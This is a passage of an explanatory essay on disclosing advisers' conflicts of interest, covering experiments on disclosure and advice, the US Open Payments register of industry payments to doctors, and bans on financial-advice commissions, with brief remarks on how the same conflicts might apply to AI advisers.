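Clients' average guesses hardly differed between the two groups, but many more clients guessed correctly when advisers faced disclosure. This was because most of those advisers declined the conflict, and advisers who declined it gave nearly accurate advice. Among advisers who accepted the conflict, disclosure no longer made advice significantly more biased. Sah and Loewenstein suggest that people who volunteer for a conflict find it harder to claim moral licence.

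Advisers who declined earned $1.79 on average, compared with $3.33 for those who accepted, so declining was not simply a way to make money. Of those who declined, 74% gave an ethical reason.

Clients who received no disclosure could do little by themselves to tell good advice from bad. They trusted conflicted and unconflicted advisers about equally, although the conflicted advisers gave advice that was 99 dots too high and the others were off by less than one dot.

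Whether an adviser can decline a conflict matters more than the headline finding that disclosure backfires. Clients must estimate the bias and correct for it when the conflict is unavoidable, and people do this badly. But an adviser who can avoid the conflict may turn down the payment rather than disclose it, which helps the client without requiring any calculation. For example, if having to disclose a 1% commission persuaded an adviser to charge a flat fee instead, the retiree would not need to know how much the commission distorts advice.

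Whether a conflict can be avoided also affects who should have to disclose it, and when. An employee cannot easily refuse a firm's commission scheme, but the firm chose the scheme and can replace it. Sah adds that advisers are more likely to turn down a payment if they already know they will have to disclose it. A public register of payments can put similar pressure on doctors, and a ban on payments removes the choice.

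The developer of an AI adviser could avoid the conflict by refusing the payments that create it. A company that had to tell every user "a fund manager pays us when you buy Fund B" might prefer to turn down the money so it could tell users that nobody pays it for their purchases.

Voluntary disclosure may be enough to discourage advisers from accepting conflicts in some circumstances. In a third experiment by Sah and Loewenstein, 39% of advisers accepted the conflict when clients would not be told about it, 16% when disclosure was compulsory and 24% when it was optional. When disclosure was optional, every adviser who declined the conflict chose to say so. But clients were notified if their adviser stayed silent, which made silence look suspicious. Ordinary investors get no such notice when an adviser doesn't mention commissions.

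Whether advisers would give up larger sums is less certain. Sah and Loewenstein argue that disclosure deters more strongly as the temptation grows, since a paid holiday is more tempting than a free pen but also more embarrassing to admit to. This assumes that clients care how large a conflict is. In one hypothetical medical scenario, patients who were told that a doctor's career would benefit from their joining a trial trusted the doctor about equally whether the benefit was small or large.

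Penalties can also influence advisers directly. Church and Kuang (2009) tested penalties with pairs of investors and advisers in *Conflicts of Interest, Disclosure, and (Costly) Sanctions*. Later researchers cite the experiment as evidence that disclosure can reduce bias when sanctions are available.

### Pressure to follow advice one distrusts

Unlike clients in the coin-jar and dot experiments, those in *The Burden of Disclosure* (Sah, Loewenstein and Cain, 2013) had all the information they needed to make the right choice, but disclosing the conflict of interest still made them choose worse.

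The clients, recruited from the public in Pittsburgh, chose between two lotteries, each with six prizes, one for each number on a die. Lottery A's top prize was a $20 voucher, while the best prizes in lottery B were worth $5. In a pilot test, 98% of people preferred A. Each client met an adviser, who gave them the full list of prizes and a recommendation, then watched them decide. Conflicted advisers could play a lottery themselves only if the client chose B, and most of them recommended B.

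When advisers kept quiet about their interest, 53% of the clients they steered toward B took it, compared with 81% when advisers disclosed it in writing. Clients who knew about the conflict trusted the advice less and were less happy with their choice, but felt more pressure to help the adviser. Sah and colleagues call this the panhandler effect. "I get a prize if you choose B" is meant as a warning, but it can sound like a request, which is awkward to refuse in person. When the top prize was raised to $50, compliance was still higher with disclosure (82%) than without it (36%).

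Advisers whose clients chose B could then play either lottery themselves. Only 33% of those who had hidden their conflict picked A, compared with 62% of those who had disclosed it. The researchers suspect that the first group took B partly to convince themselves that they had given decent advice, whereas disclosure had relieved the second group of guilt. This is some of the better evidence for moral licence, although the gap in the second experiment was smaller and could have been due to chance.

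The pressure depended heavily on how clients learned of the conflict and where they made their decision:

- When advisers disclosed the conflict themselves, 92% of clients followed the bad advice. If the experimenters disclosed it instead, 72% did when the adviser knew that the client knew, and 47% did when the adviser did not.
- In another experiment, 88% of clients followed the bad advice in front of an adviser who had disclosed a conflict. After the adviser left and they could reconsider, the figure fell to 50%.
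- Clients who made their only decision in private still followed the advice more often after disclosure, 59% against 15%.

These clients would pass most tests of informed consent. They knew about the conflict, understood both options and thought A was better. But social pressure made it hard to refuse, so their consent was less voluntary. A regulator that asked only whether clients had understood the disclosure would have missed that pressure.

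Clients may also fear insulting the adviser. If a patient turns down a treatment after learning that the doctor profits from it, the doctor may conclude that the patient suspects corruption. Sah calls this fear insinuation anxiety and describes an experiment on a ferry between Long Island and Connecticut. A professional-looking man offered passengers $5 for completing a survey, then let them swap the money for a lottery ticket worth slightly less on average. The ticket was chosen by 8% of passengers when he gave no advice and 20% when he recommended it. When he added that he would get a bonus if they took it, 42% did, although they trusted him less.

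In a hypothetical scenario, people who listened to a recorded doctor disclose a referral fee reported less trust and more insinuation anxiety, the worry that refusing advice would imply the doctor is biased. They were no more likely to accept the doctor's advice, and in similar scenarios disclosure made people less likely to accept it. Lower trust makes people less willing to accept advice, while insinuation anxiety makes them more willing but is probably weaker when the doctor is only a voice on a recording.

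Embarrassment about rejecting advice may also be weaker with software, since there is no human adviser to offend. If so, clients of AI advisers could find it easier to act on a disclosure. Yet disclosure did not weaken a chatbot's influence in Greubel and colleagues' experiment, so embarrassment is unlikely to be the only reason disclosures fail.

### When disclosure increases trust or changes nothing

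Men with early prostate cancer often have to choose between surgery and radiation, which have similar five-year outcomes. They usually hear the diagnosis from a surgeon, and some surgeons admit a bias toward surgery. Sah, Fagerlin and Ubel (2016), in *Effect of physician disclosure of specialty bias on patient trust*, studied recordings of these conversations at American veterans' hospitals. Of the patients whose surgeon admitted a bias, 71% had surgery, compared with 26% of the others. According to University of Utah Health's *When Doctors Admit Bias, Patients Are More Likely to Trust Them* (2016), the association remained after the researchers accounted for cancer stage, demographics and how much patients wanted to share in the decision.

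Even so, most of that gap probably had other causes. Surgeons who disclosed a bias also recommended surgery more strongly. When researchers randomly assigned 447 healthy men to watch an actor play the surgeon with or without the disclosure, 74% chose surgery after hearing it and 65% without it, a difference of 9 percentage points instead of 45. The men who heard the disclosure also trusted the surgeon's expertise more. The script may help explain this, because the surgeon admitted the bias and then emphasized that expertise by reminding patients that surgeons know more about surgery than radiation.

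The retiree's adviser could do much the same by saying "I work closely with the managers of Fund B". Sah found a similar effect with a sponsored blog post recommending a website for apartment hunters. Readers found the post more persuasive when it disclosed the payment, though fewer than half remembered the disclosure. Asking them to write down their thoughts about the disclosure reduced the effect, but the post was often still at least as persuasive as one with no disclosure. Another remedy is to tell clients why the adviser is disclosing the conflict. Taha and Petrocelli (2015), in *Disclosures About Disclosures*, found that people discounted advice more when they learned that the law required the adviser to disclose the conflict.

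The best test in ordinary practice is *Patient responses to physician disclosures of industry conflicts of interest* (Rose, Sah and colleagues, 2021), a study of 1,903 patients at a large American hospital who had appointments with doctors earning more than $20,000 a year from industry. The researchers randomly chose some patients to receive a disclosure with their appointment reminder. The disclosure came from the hospital rather than the doctor, and patients could read it at home and change their minds in private, so it avoided most of the pressure that clients felt in the lottery experiments.

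In the survey after their appointments, patients who had received a disclosure letter knew significantly more about their doctors' payments than other patients did. But they trusted the doctor and the hospital as much as the others, and they did not miss or cancel more appointments. Explaining the risks or benefits of such payments made no difference. According to Sah, only 6% of the patients who remembered the letter thought it had affected their opinion of the doctor.

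Sah interprets this as motivated reasoning, since sick people find it unpleasant to doubt their doctor. But some patients may have reasonably decided that the payments did not affect their own treatment. The trial measured knowledge, trust and attendance, and did not establish whether patients received different treatment or better advice from their doctors. It does show that an easily understood disclosure, delivered under good conditions, can leave clients' behaviour unchanged.

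### Second opinions

Patients might have made more use of the letters if they could easily have seen another doctor. Sah reports that people trust their first adviser more when a second opinion is expensive, perhaps because doubt is uncomfortable when they cannot act on it. Sah and colleagues argue that disclosure should work better when clients can compare several opinions, because they can then see which advisers have a conflict and listen to the others. If enough clients left advisers because of conflicts, advisers would also have more reason to avoid them.

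However, the prospect of a second opinion may change the first adviser's advice. Sah, Fagerlin and Ubel found that surgeons in the prostate cancer consultations recommended surgery more strongly when they discussed the possibility of seeing a specialist in another field. The surgeons may have been trying to keep the patient, or those who most favoured surgery may have felt most obliged to mention the alternative. The recordings alone don't show which explanation is right. Either way, a patient who hears about a second opinion but doesn't get one could receive more one-sided advice than a patient who never hears of it.

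The retiree would have to find another adviser, explain the same finances again and perhaps pay another fee. Asking a second chatbot takes a few minutes and may be free, which removes one reason for sticking with the first. A second opinion would help only if the second chatbot's developer had no interest in selling Fund B.

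## The public register of drug-company payments to American doctors

American doctors can accept meals, travel, speaking fees, consulting fees and research money from the companies whose drugs and devices they choose for patients. The Physician Payments Sunshine Act, which Congress passed in 2010 as part of the Affordable Care Act, requires companies to report what they give, and the government publishes the reports on a website called Open Payments. The Act does not ban any payments, though other federal laws ban kickbacks and some kinds of self-referral. Companies began recording payments under the Act in August 2013, and the website opened in September 2014.

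The public register might help patients choose their doctors, lead companies to pay doctors less, and change what doctors prescribe even if their patients never look them up. Researchers have found little sign that patients use the register, mixed effects on what companies pay, and a modest change in what doctors prescribe.

### Who reports what

The Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that administers the largest public health insurance programmes, runs the register. Manufacturers of drugs, devices, biological products and medical supplies, and organizations that buy for groups of hospitals, must report what they give to teaching hospitals and physicians. The requirement excludes trainees and physicians the company employs. Since 2021 they have also reported payments to nurse practitioners, physician assistants and members of a few similar professions.

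The 2026 reporting thresholds in CMS's *Data Collection* are $13.82 for a single payment and $138.13 for a year's total. A company that buys a doctor a $20 lunch must report it. If the lunches cost $12 each, the company can buy eleven in a year without reporting any, but a twelfth brings the total to $144, and it must then report all twelve. Each record gives the recipient, the amount and any drug or device the payment relates to.

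CMS sorts the records into general payments (meals, gifts, travel, fees), research payments made under a formal agreement, and ownership interests that physicians or their close relatives hold in a company. Companies can ask for a delay of up to four years in publishing some payments tied to research and development.

CMS's *What is the Open Payments Program?* describes the yearly cycle. Companies submit the previous year's records in February and March. Doctors then have 45 days, from April 1 to May 15, to check the entries under their names and dispute any that look wrong. Companies have 15 more days to make corrections before CMS publishes the records by June 30. CMS does not mediate disputes, so a doctor who disputes a $3,000 consulting fee must settle it with the company that reported it. Doctors who miss the spring window can still dispute the 2025 records until December 31, 2026, according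 to PALTmed's *Policy Snapshot* (2026), and any changes will appear in a later update.

For 2025, CMS's *Data Overview* lists 17.07 million records worth $14.67 billion, from 1,833 companies. Research accounted for $9.50 billion, general payments for $3.92 billion and ownership interests for $1.25 billion. The records cover 667,898 physicians, 362,261 other practitioners and 1,327 teaching hospitals. The ownership figure is the market value of doctors' holdings, so the total overstates what companies handed over during the year.

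Enforcement is light. In fiscal year 2025, CMS completed four audits, sent nine formal warning letters and imposed no fines, according to its *Fiscal Year 2025 Annual Report on the Open Payments Program* (2026). It also contacted 1,211 companies about compliance, and some of that work led to corrections or updates in 2,170 records. CMS does not comment on which relationships are conflicts of interest and leaves that judgment to readers of the data.

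### Few patients look

In the survey for *Towards Patient-Centered Conflicts of Interest Policy*, 63.5% of 1,005 American adults said it was somewhat or very important to know whether a doctor accepts free dinners or payment for lectures. The question opened with a statement that such benefits can make doctors more likely to prescribe a company's products, which probably raised the figure.

Far fewer people act on that interest. In *Effect of the public disclosure of industry payments information on patients*, Kanter, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) surveyed 2,180 adults around the time the website opened in September 2014 and again two years later. The comparison group was residents of Massachusetts, Minnesota and Vermont, which already published payments under state law. By 2016, 13% of respondents knew that the information was public and only 3% knew whether their own doctor had received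 anything. The website had not increased the latter share. An earlier survey had found that 1.5% of people had used the database. Yet about 65% of patients were seeing a doctor who took industry money.

Suppose a patient checks the register and learns that her cardiologist received $2,400 from the maker of a drug she takes. In *Evaluating Open Payments* (2019), Genevieve Kanter and George Loewenstein ask what she should do next. She could change doctors or stop following the advice, but either might harm her if the advice was good. She might also take the payment as a sign that the cardiologist is eminent. Kanter and Loewenstein think it perverse to make patients interpret the payments, and propose that someone better informed do it for them. For instance, a health insurer could offer a network of doctors certified to have attended no industry meals and given no industry talks.

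The register may have reached patients indirectly, through the news. In *US Nationwide Disclosure of Industry Payments and Public Trust in Physicians*, Kanter, Carpenter and colleagues (2019) used the same surveys to follow 1,388 people who kept the same doctor. Their average trust in that doctor started at 20.5 on a scale from 5 to 25. After the website opened, that trust fell by 0.56 points, or 2.7%, relative to trust in states that already had disclosure laws. Trust in the profession as a whole fell by 0.35 points.

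A 2.7% fall in trust is small, and the comparison group had only 144 people. The result is still troubling because hardly any respondents knew whether their own doctor had been paid, so they could not have directed their distrust at the doctors who took money. Kanter and colleagues suspect that the fall came from press coverage, which concentrated on a few doctors with enormous payments, although the median physician on the register received $201 in 2015. By contrast, the hospital patients who received letters about their own doctors' payments trusted those doctors as much as before.

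The trust study is also limited because it included only people who stayed with one doctor, which excluded anyone who had switched because of a payment. There cannot have been many such people, since so few checked the database.

### What companies pay

If disclosure embarrassed companies and doctors into giving up payments, the totals should have fallen. CMS's figures since 2018 do not show a fall:

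| Year | General payments | Research payments | Total, including ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | $3.12 billion | $6.30 billion | $11.07 billion |
| 2019 | $3.72 billion | $6.64 billion | $11.98 billion |
| 2020 | $2.19 billion | $7.05 billion | $10.63 billion |
| 2021 | $3.27 billion | $7.82 billion | $12.64 billion |
| 2022 | $3.84 billion | $8.11 billion | $13.11 billion |
| 2023 | $3.32 billion | $8.43 billion | $13.14 billion |
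| 2024 | $3.33 billion | $8.52 billion | $13.18 billion |
| 2025 | $3.92 billion | $9.50 billion | $14.67 billion |

Most of the growth is in research payments. General payments, which include the meals and speaking fees that worry critics most, rose by 26% between 2018 and 2025. The reporting threshold, which CMS raises in line with consumer prices, rose by 28%. So general payments roughly kept pace with inflation, even though companies began reporting payments to nurse practitioners and physician assistants partway through that period.

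Totals alone cannot show what companies would have paid without the law. In *Assessing the impact of the Physician Payments Sunshine Act*, Cheng, Duan and Zhou (2024) tried to estimate the law's effect on meals and travel paid for by AstraZeneca, Eli Lilly, Novartis and Pfizer between 2012 and 2019. Spending on both fell overall after 2014. To separate the law from other causes, they compared Massachusetts and Minnesota, which already required disclosure, with neighbouring states where the federal law was new. Relative to either state, the four companies bought meals for almost 900 fewer doctors a year in the average neighbouring state. Travel payments showed no significant change in the main analysis. Each comparison used only 16 yearly figures, so it could easily have missed a moderate effect.

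The design of a disclosure law seems to matter. Minnesota's 1994 law required only aggregated reports of payments above $100, and the public could not see them until 2010. Massachusetts passed a much tougher law, which requires companies to report every payment of at least $50 with the recipient's name, in a searchable database, and allows fines of up to $5,000 for each deliberate violation. In *From symbolism to substance* (2025), Cheng, Duan and Zhou compared each of four states with disclosure laws to a similar state without one, and concluded that only the Massachusetts law made a difference, cutting travel payments by 44%.

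The researchers inferred that number from what happened in Maryland, the state they matched with Massachusetts, after the federal law came in. Their earlier study of the same four companies compared Massachusetts with its neighbours and found no clear change in travel. The effect may not be very reliable, since it appears with one comparison state but not with others.

Guo, Sriram and Manchanda (2017), in *The Effect of Information Disclosure on Industry Payments to Physicians*, found that the doctors who prescribed most heavily continued to receive high consulting and speaking fees after payments were made public. The data are also useful to companies. Healthcare Brew's *Pharma companies paid providers $14.7 billion in 2025. What does that mean?* (2026) describes an article by several Bayer employees on using the register to study how competitors deal with doctors and to find new doctors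 for sales teams to approach. Kanter and Loewenstein also worry that doctors who see what companies pay their colleagues may feel entitled to the same, much as published salaries seem to have pushed up executive pay.

### What doctors prescribe

The best evidence that the federal law changed medical decisions comes from statins, cholesterol-lowering drugs sold as both expensive brands and cheap generics. In *Impact of the Affordable Care Act's Physician Payments Sunshine Act*, Li, Wu and colleagues studied 1,249 doctors in counties along the borders of Massachusetts and Vermont. Those two states already had disclosure laws, while neighboring New York, New Hampshire and Rhode Island did not. Any region-wide change should have appeared on both sides of the border, so the researchers attributed the difference between the two sides to the new law.

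New prescriptions for branded statins fell by about 2% after the government proposed its rules in December 2011, and by about 7% once companies began recording payments in August 2013. The fall was 15% among the third of doctors whose patients had the highest drug spending beforehand, while prescribing by the other two-thirds hardly changed.

The timing rules out patients as the main cause. By August 2014, the month before anyone could look up a doctor on the website, branded prescriptions had fallen 10.9% from their November 2011 level, relative to the comparison counties. They changed little after that. Doctors may have turned down payments in advance or become more careful about expensive brands, or companies may have stopped offering payments. Li and colleagues could not tell which, because they had no record of what each doctor received before the law.

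This feature of the register is attractive for a patient like the cardiologist's, who does not have to find the website, interpret a payment or confront anyone. Similarly, in the dot-counting experiments, most advisers who expected disclosure declined the conflict of interest. The effect still depends on doctors expecting somebody to read the entries, and Kanter and Loewenstein note that journalists and the Department of Justice have used them to pick out doctors for investigation.

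A fall in branded prescriptions does not necessarily benefit patients. If doctors had switched patients to generics, generic prescriptions should have risen, but they did not. Li and colleagues therefore could not rule out that some patients who needed a statin went without one.

Matthew Chao and Ian Larkin found a similar pattern after the Massachusetts law of 2009. Their study, summarized in UCLA Anderson Review's *Public Disclosure of Drug Company Gifts*, covered 254 drugs and compared more than 2,700 doctors at Massachusetts academic medical centres with nearly 2,600 in four other states. They estimated that the law led the Massachusetts doctors to write 135,000 fewer prescriptions for marketed brand-name drugs over two years, a decline of about 4%. Prescriptions for generics again did not rise to match, though some of the brand-name drugs, such as antacids and sleeping pills, have over-the-counter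 substitutes.

Doctors who received the most money did not change significantly, and Chao and Larkin conclude that bans may be necessary for them. This seems to conflict with the statin study, where the doctors with the highest drug spending changed most. The way the researchers grouped doctors may partly explain the difference. Li and colleagues sorted them by drug spending before the federal law. Chao and Larkin describe their unresponsive group as doctors who accepted many meals *after* the Massachusetts law, so it would have excluded any doctor whom disclosure had persuaded to refuse meals.

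Other studies found smaller effects. Earlier work cited by Cheng and colleagues found that the weaker laws in Maine and West Virginia had negligible effects on branded prescribing. Nadeem, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Sunshine Act expansion and the prescription of generic medications*, used records on 1.25 million clinicians to study the federal Act's extension to nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 2021. They estimated that it raised the generic share of these practitioners' prescriptions by 0.23 percentage points, too little to matter clinically. Generics already made up about 85% of what they prescribed, so the law had less scope to change their prescribing than it had with branded statins.

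### What a payment proves

Because the register lists recipients by name, researchers can match payments to prescribing records. BMJ Group, a medical publisher, describes a 2025 analysis of 7,401 neurologists who prescribed drugs for multiple sclerosis. Between 2015 and 2019, 78.5% of them received something from the industry, $163.6 million in all, with 95% of the money going to a tenth of the recipients. Neurologists paid by a company were 13% more likely to prescribe its drugs than those it had not paid. The association grew with the size and persistence of the payments:

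| Payment from a company | Greater likelihood of prescribing its drugs |
|---|---|
| $50 | 10% |
| $500 | 26% |
| $1,000 | 29% |
| $5,000 | 50% |
| Payments in one year | 12% |
| Payments in five consecutive years | 78% |

Payments in the same year went with a 34% greater likelihood, and payments four years earlier with only 3%.

This pattern would appear if money changes prescriptions and its influence fades, but much of it would also appear if companies pay doctors who already like their drugs. A company might naturally hire a neurologist who has prescribed its drug for years and thinks highly of it as a speaker, and may stop hiring the neurologist when he or she switches to another drug. The researchers found that companies seemed to seek out high-volume prescribers. The link between larger payments and more prescribing doesn't show which explanation is right, since companies have reason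 to spend most on the doctors who prescribe their drugs most.

A simple comparison of paid and unpaid doctors will also understate the effect of company meals if companies target doctors who rarely prescribe a drug. According to Penn LDI's *Why Your Doctor Shouldn't Accept That Sandwich*, Grennan and colleagues found a 73% increase in statin prescribing in their study of company meals, mostly among cardiologists who had prescribed the statin at low or moderate rates.

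The statin and Massachusetts studies avoid some of these problems because the doctors did not choose when the laws took effect. They are good evidence that disclosure laws can change prescribing, but weaker evidence about the effect of payments themselves, since a doctor who had never taken a company's money might also have become more cautious about brand-name drugs.

The American Medical Association, the largest organization of American doctors, emphasizes that payments do not necessarily imply undue influence. This is right about individual entries in the register, since some payments fund research or expert advice that a company needs, and contact with companies can inform doctors. One study mentioned in UCLA Anderson Review found that news of a drug's harmful side effects spread faster among doctors with industry ties. But if the meals were mainly meant to inform doctors, disclosure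 should have reduced prescriptions most for new drugs, which doctors know least about. Chao and Larkin found that disclosure affected prescriptions for new drugs less than those for older ones.

Oncology provides more direct evidence against the innocent explanation. Healthcare Brew reports that, in a May 2026 study, oncologists were more likely to prescribe a treatment after a related payment, even when the treatment was not considered best practice. Such a test needs a standard of good treatment independent of the doctor being studied, and human specialists supplied one. The neurologist study had no such standard, so it could not establish whether any prescription was inappropriate. Payment records for a superhuman medical adviser would be just as easy to collect, but anyone comparing its choices with human guidelines could mistake an improvement for a bias.

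### What stays off the register

Money can reach doctors without appearing on Open Payments. Aaron Mitchell, who worked on the oncology study, told Healthcare Brew that many drugmakers fund non-profits, whose payments need not be reported. Companies must report some payments they route through intermediaries, such as medical societies, so the gap is presumably money that a non-profit gives out as its own. Kanter and Loewenstein add that the register covers only companies with products on the market, which excludes a doctor's stake in a start-up.

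The register also has a newer gap, which concerns makers of medical AI. Psychiatric News' *Physician Payments by Companies With AI-Powered Medical Devices Increasing* summarizes an analysis by David-Dan Nguyen and colleagues, who looked for payments linked to the 846 devices on the Food and Drug Administration's list of AI-enabled products. They found $120.2 million in payments between 2017 and 2023, but could link payments to only 79 of the devices. General payments rose from $6.6 million to $13.3 million a year over the period.

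Some of the other 767 devices may have involved no payments. Nguyen and colleagues think a more likely explanation is a mixture of gaps in the rules, uneven compliance and uncertainty about how the law classifies AI tools. AuntMinnie's *AI industry paid $39.7M for radiology devices between 2017 and 2023* explains, for example, that many radiology products may fall outside the reporting requirements because of how regulators cleared them or how insurers pay for them. Software that takes notes during appointments or drafts replies to patients' messages is not on the list because the Food and Drug Administration does not evaluate it.

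The register may also miss a payment because of who receives it. Hospitals often choose AI tools through a committee, and Kanter points out in an article reprinted in the Connecticut Hospital Association's *Daily News Clip* (2025) that companies do not have to report payments to committee members who are administrators rather than clinicians. A doctor could have no payments on record and still rely every day on software chosen by an administrator who took money from the company that sells it.

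The register omits the many biases that involve no payment from a company. A surgeon may earn more by operating than by referring a patient for radiation, or may sincerely overrate surgery. An AI adviser's training may leave it with an unjustified preference for one drug. If a drugmaker paid a chatbot's developer to favour its statin, the Sunshine Act would not require a report either, because a software developer is neither a clinician nor a teaching hospital.

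## Bans on commissions for financial advice

Between the end of 2012 and the start of 2014, Britain, the Netherlands and Australia banned commissions on many of the products that financial advisers recommend. These bans are stricter than the rules for doctors, who can keep the payments listed on the Open Payments register. The European Union has been debating since 2023 whether to adopt a partial ban.

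### What the bans cover

Britain's ban was part of the Retail Distribution Review, which also raised the qualifications advisers need. Before the reforms, a fund manager or insurer decided what to pay an adviser for a sale. Now the adviser agrees a charge with the client and may not take commission from the provider. The provider can still deduct the agreed charge from the client's investment and pass it to the adviser, so the client doesn't have to pay separately. But the charge should not depend on which of several similar products the adviser picks.

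| Country | Start | What the ban covers | Main exceptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | End of 2012 | Advice on funds, pensions and other retail investments | Mortgages, ordinary insurance, sales without advice, and yearly commission on older investments |
| Netherlands | January 2013, extended to investments in January 2014 | Mortgages, pensions, life insurance and investments, including investments bought without advice | Simple insurance, such as car and home cover |
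| Australia | July 2013 | Any benefit that could reasonably be expected to influence advice to ordinary clients | Mortgage broking, general insurance, life insurance (with a cap since 2018), and older arrangements until 2021 |

Exempting older investments from the ban gave advisers a new reason to keep clients in them. If a client moved out of an expensive fund bought in 2010, the adviser's yearly commission stopped.

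Dutch lawmakers also worried that a bank advising on its own products could hide the cost of advice in the product's price and appear to advise for free, while an independent adviser had to charge a visible fee. Dutch banks and insurers must therefore also charge separately for advice on their own products.

### The European Union's Retail Investment Strategy

Since 2018, EU law has banned commissions for portfolio managers and for advisers who call themselves independent. Other advisers may accept them if the payment improves the service to the client, a condition open to wide interpretation. Member states can set stricter rules, as the Netherlands has.

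The European Commission, which drafts EU laws, considered banning commissions altogether. Mairead McGuinness, then its financial services commissioner, argued that products carrying commissions cost ordinary investors about 35% more on average. That difference overstates how much money investors waste, because some of it pays for advice that other investors buy separately. Germany and Austria were among the governments that objected to a full ban.

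The Commission's proposal of 24 May 2023 was much narrower. It would have banned commissions only on execution-only sales, in which the client buys without advice. Commissions on these sales were the hardest to defend because clients were paying for advice they did not receive, even though there was no recommendation for the commission to bias.

In June 2024 the Council, which represents the member states' governments, removed even that ban and proposed extra safeguards instead, as the European Parliament's *EU strategy for retail investors* records. Parliament and the Council reached a political deal on 18 December 2025, according to the law firm Matheson. Another law firm, Linklaters, says the final text changed the tests a commission must pass, let each country impose its own ban, and required firms to compare their products with similar ones to show that they offered value for money.

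Germany, France, Poland, the Czech Republic and Luxembourg were still unhappy. They had made their approval depend on eight demands, including changes to the commission rules, and thought the Council had not properly met those demands. National ambassadors let the text through anyway (Mitra, 2026, *Member states split over EU retail strategy*).

On 12 November 2026 Parliament rejected the directive by 300 votes to 286, according to Ostfriesen-Zeitung's *Kapitalmärkte*. Its approval had been expected to be a formality. Members who wanted stricter rules joined those who wanted fewer in defeating the compromise. René Repasi, who leads the German Social Democrats in Parliament, complained that the text would have overloaded consumers with information and contained no commission ban. Markus Ferber, a German conservative, objected to another layer of regulation. The fund industry had also lobbied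 for a no vote, and EFAMA's *Open letter to MEPs on RIS* called the package "largely still a black box".

The investor group Better Finance thought even the weakened deal was better than the existing law, according to Mulder (2026) in the openly partisan newsletter *EU Friday*. Parliament did adopt a separate regulation on the information sheets that accompany investment products. The rejected directive is now with the Council (EPRS, *Plenary round-up*, 2026).

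By 4 December a paper called "RIS Essentials" was circulating as a proposal to revive the directive. Mulder reports that it would drop the new commission test, the comparisons with similar products, and an annual statement showing clients what commissions had cost them in total. The 2018 rules remain in force, and most European advisers can still take commissions.

### When commissions distort advice

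The standard analysis of commissions is by the economists Roman Inderst and Marco Ottaviani. In *How (Not) to Pay for Advice* (2012), they argue that a commission can exploit clients or pay for useful work, depending largely on what clients understand about it.

Suppose an investment product is worth £2,000 to a client it suits and nothing to anyone else, and costs the provider £1,000 to supply. Among 100 clients, the chance that it suits them is spread evenly from 0% to 100%, and only the adviser can find out each client's chance. The product is worth selling only to clients whose chance is above 50%.

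The adviser receives a commission *c* for each sale, but expects to lose £200 in complaints, reputation and guilt if the product turns out not to suit the client. If *q* is the chance that it does suit, the adviser gains by recommending it whenever

*c* > (1 − *q*) × £200

With a £100 commission, the adviser recommends the product to exactly the right people, those with a chance above 50% that it suits them. At £150, the adviser also recommends it to everyone whose chance is between 25% and 50%.

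The provider sets the commission and charges as much as clients will pay. Clients who understand how the commission affects the advice will pay less for a recommendation when the commission is high, while trusting clients assume the advice is unbiased and pay £1,500 whatever the commission.

| For every 100 clients | Commission of £100 | Commission of £150 |
|---|---|---|
| Clients advised to buy | 50 | 75 |
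| Average value of the product to those who buy | £1,500 | £1,250 |
| Provider's profit if clients understand the commission | £20,000 | £7,500 |
| Provider's profit if clients trust the advice | £20,000 | £26,250 |

The provider keeps the commission low when clients understand it, because raising it would lose money. If they don't understand it, the higher commission is more profitable, and the average buyer pays £1,500 for something worth £1,250.

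Inderst and Ottaviani conclude that compulsory disclosure can help trusting clients by making them wary. In practice, clients may not become wary enough, since those in the coin-jar and house-price experiments corrected too little for conflicts of interest they knew about.

The model also gives the best theoretical argument against a ban. With no commission and no fee, the adviser in the example risks £200 on every recommendation and gains nothing, so the safest course is to recommend nothing. The 50 clients who should have bought the product then go without it.

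A flat fee from the client would keep the adviser in business but not reward careful work. Under the £100 commission, an adviser who recommends the product to everyone without investigating breaks even on average. One who investigates and recommends it only to the half of clients it suits earns an average of £25 per client, so investigating is profitable if it costs less than £25. Under a flat fee, the adviser earns the same without investigating, and the client can't tell whether the adviser investigated.

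How much this matters depends on advisers' other duties. A regulator can supply the missing incentive by punishing advisers who fail to investigate, but it then has to judge how well they investigated. All three countries with bans also require advisers to give suitable advice.

In a companion paper, *Competition through Commissions and Kickbacks* (2012), Inderst and Ottaviani add that a provider with low costs can afford a bigger commission. Commissions can therefore steer clients toward products that are cheaper to supply, and a ban removes that effect. But there is little reason to expect the provider to pass the saving on to clients who can't compare prices themselves.

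### What changed after the bans

In Britain, the clearest improvement was in what advisers recommended. Sinclair reported in *RDR is working, FCA declares* that the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), the country's financial regulator, concluded in its first review of the reforms that they had reduced bias toward particular products. Sales of products that had paid high commissions fell, while sales of cheap index funds rose. Index funds were also growing quickly in America, which had no such ban, so the reforms probably explain only part of that growth.

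An international comparison of fund fees is similarly ambiguous. In 2022 the research company Morningstar gave its top grade to Australia and the Netherlands, which had banned commissions, and to the United States, which had not.

The cost of advice itself did not clearly fall. The FCA's *Evaluation of the impact of the Retail Distribution Review* (2020) put the average charge at 2.4% of the money invested for initial advice and 0.8% a year for continuing advice. Fund and portfolio charges added 1.1% a year, bringing the continuing total to 1.9%. For comparison, the commission that tempted the retiree's adviser was 1% a year.

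The FCA found little sign of the price competition that open pricing was supposed to create among advisers. More than 80% of ongoing advice services charged one of three round percentages, and those charging 1% a year did not noticeably differ from those charging 0.5%. Most firms lost fewer than 5% of their regular clients to rivals each year. Many clients did not know what they were paying and judged the value of the advice by how their investments had performed. A ban can therefore stop providers from paying advisers without leading clients to compare advisers carefully.

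The number of British advisers fell from about 40,000 at the end of 2011 to about 31,000 a year later, just before the ban took effect. The FCA counted some 27,000 in 2020, though its count may not cover exactly the same group as the earlier figures. Many of those who left had worked for banks, several of which stopped advising ordinary customers. Tougher qualification requirements, introduced at the same time as the ban, presumably drove out others.

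Australia lost a larger share of its advisers, but the decline came later. It had about 28,000 at the end of 2018, more than five years after the ban began, and fewer than 16,000 by 2023. New education requirements and the banks' withdrawal from financial advice after a public inquiry into their misconduct fit that timing much better than the commission ban does.

Few British people with small savings receive advice. The FCA found that the chance rises steeply with wealth:

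| British adults in 2020 | Share who took regulated advice in the past year |
|---|---|
| All adults | 8% |
| More than £10,000 to invest | 17% |
| £100,000 to £250,000 to invest | 25% |
| More than £250,000 to invest | 38% |

The share of all adults had been 6% in 2017, according to Financial Reporter's *Progress in adviser market moving at a 'glacial pace' following FCA reviews*. The trend is encouraging, but both surveys came years after the ban, so they can't show how many people it had cut off from advice.

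### The advice gap

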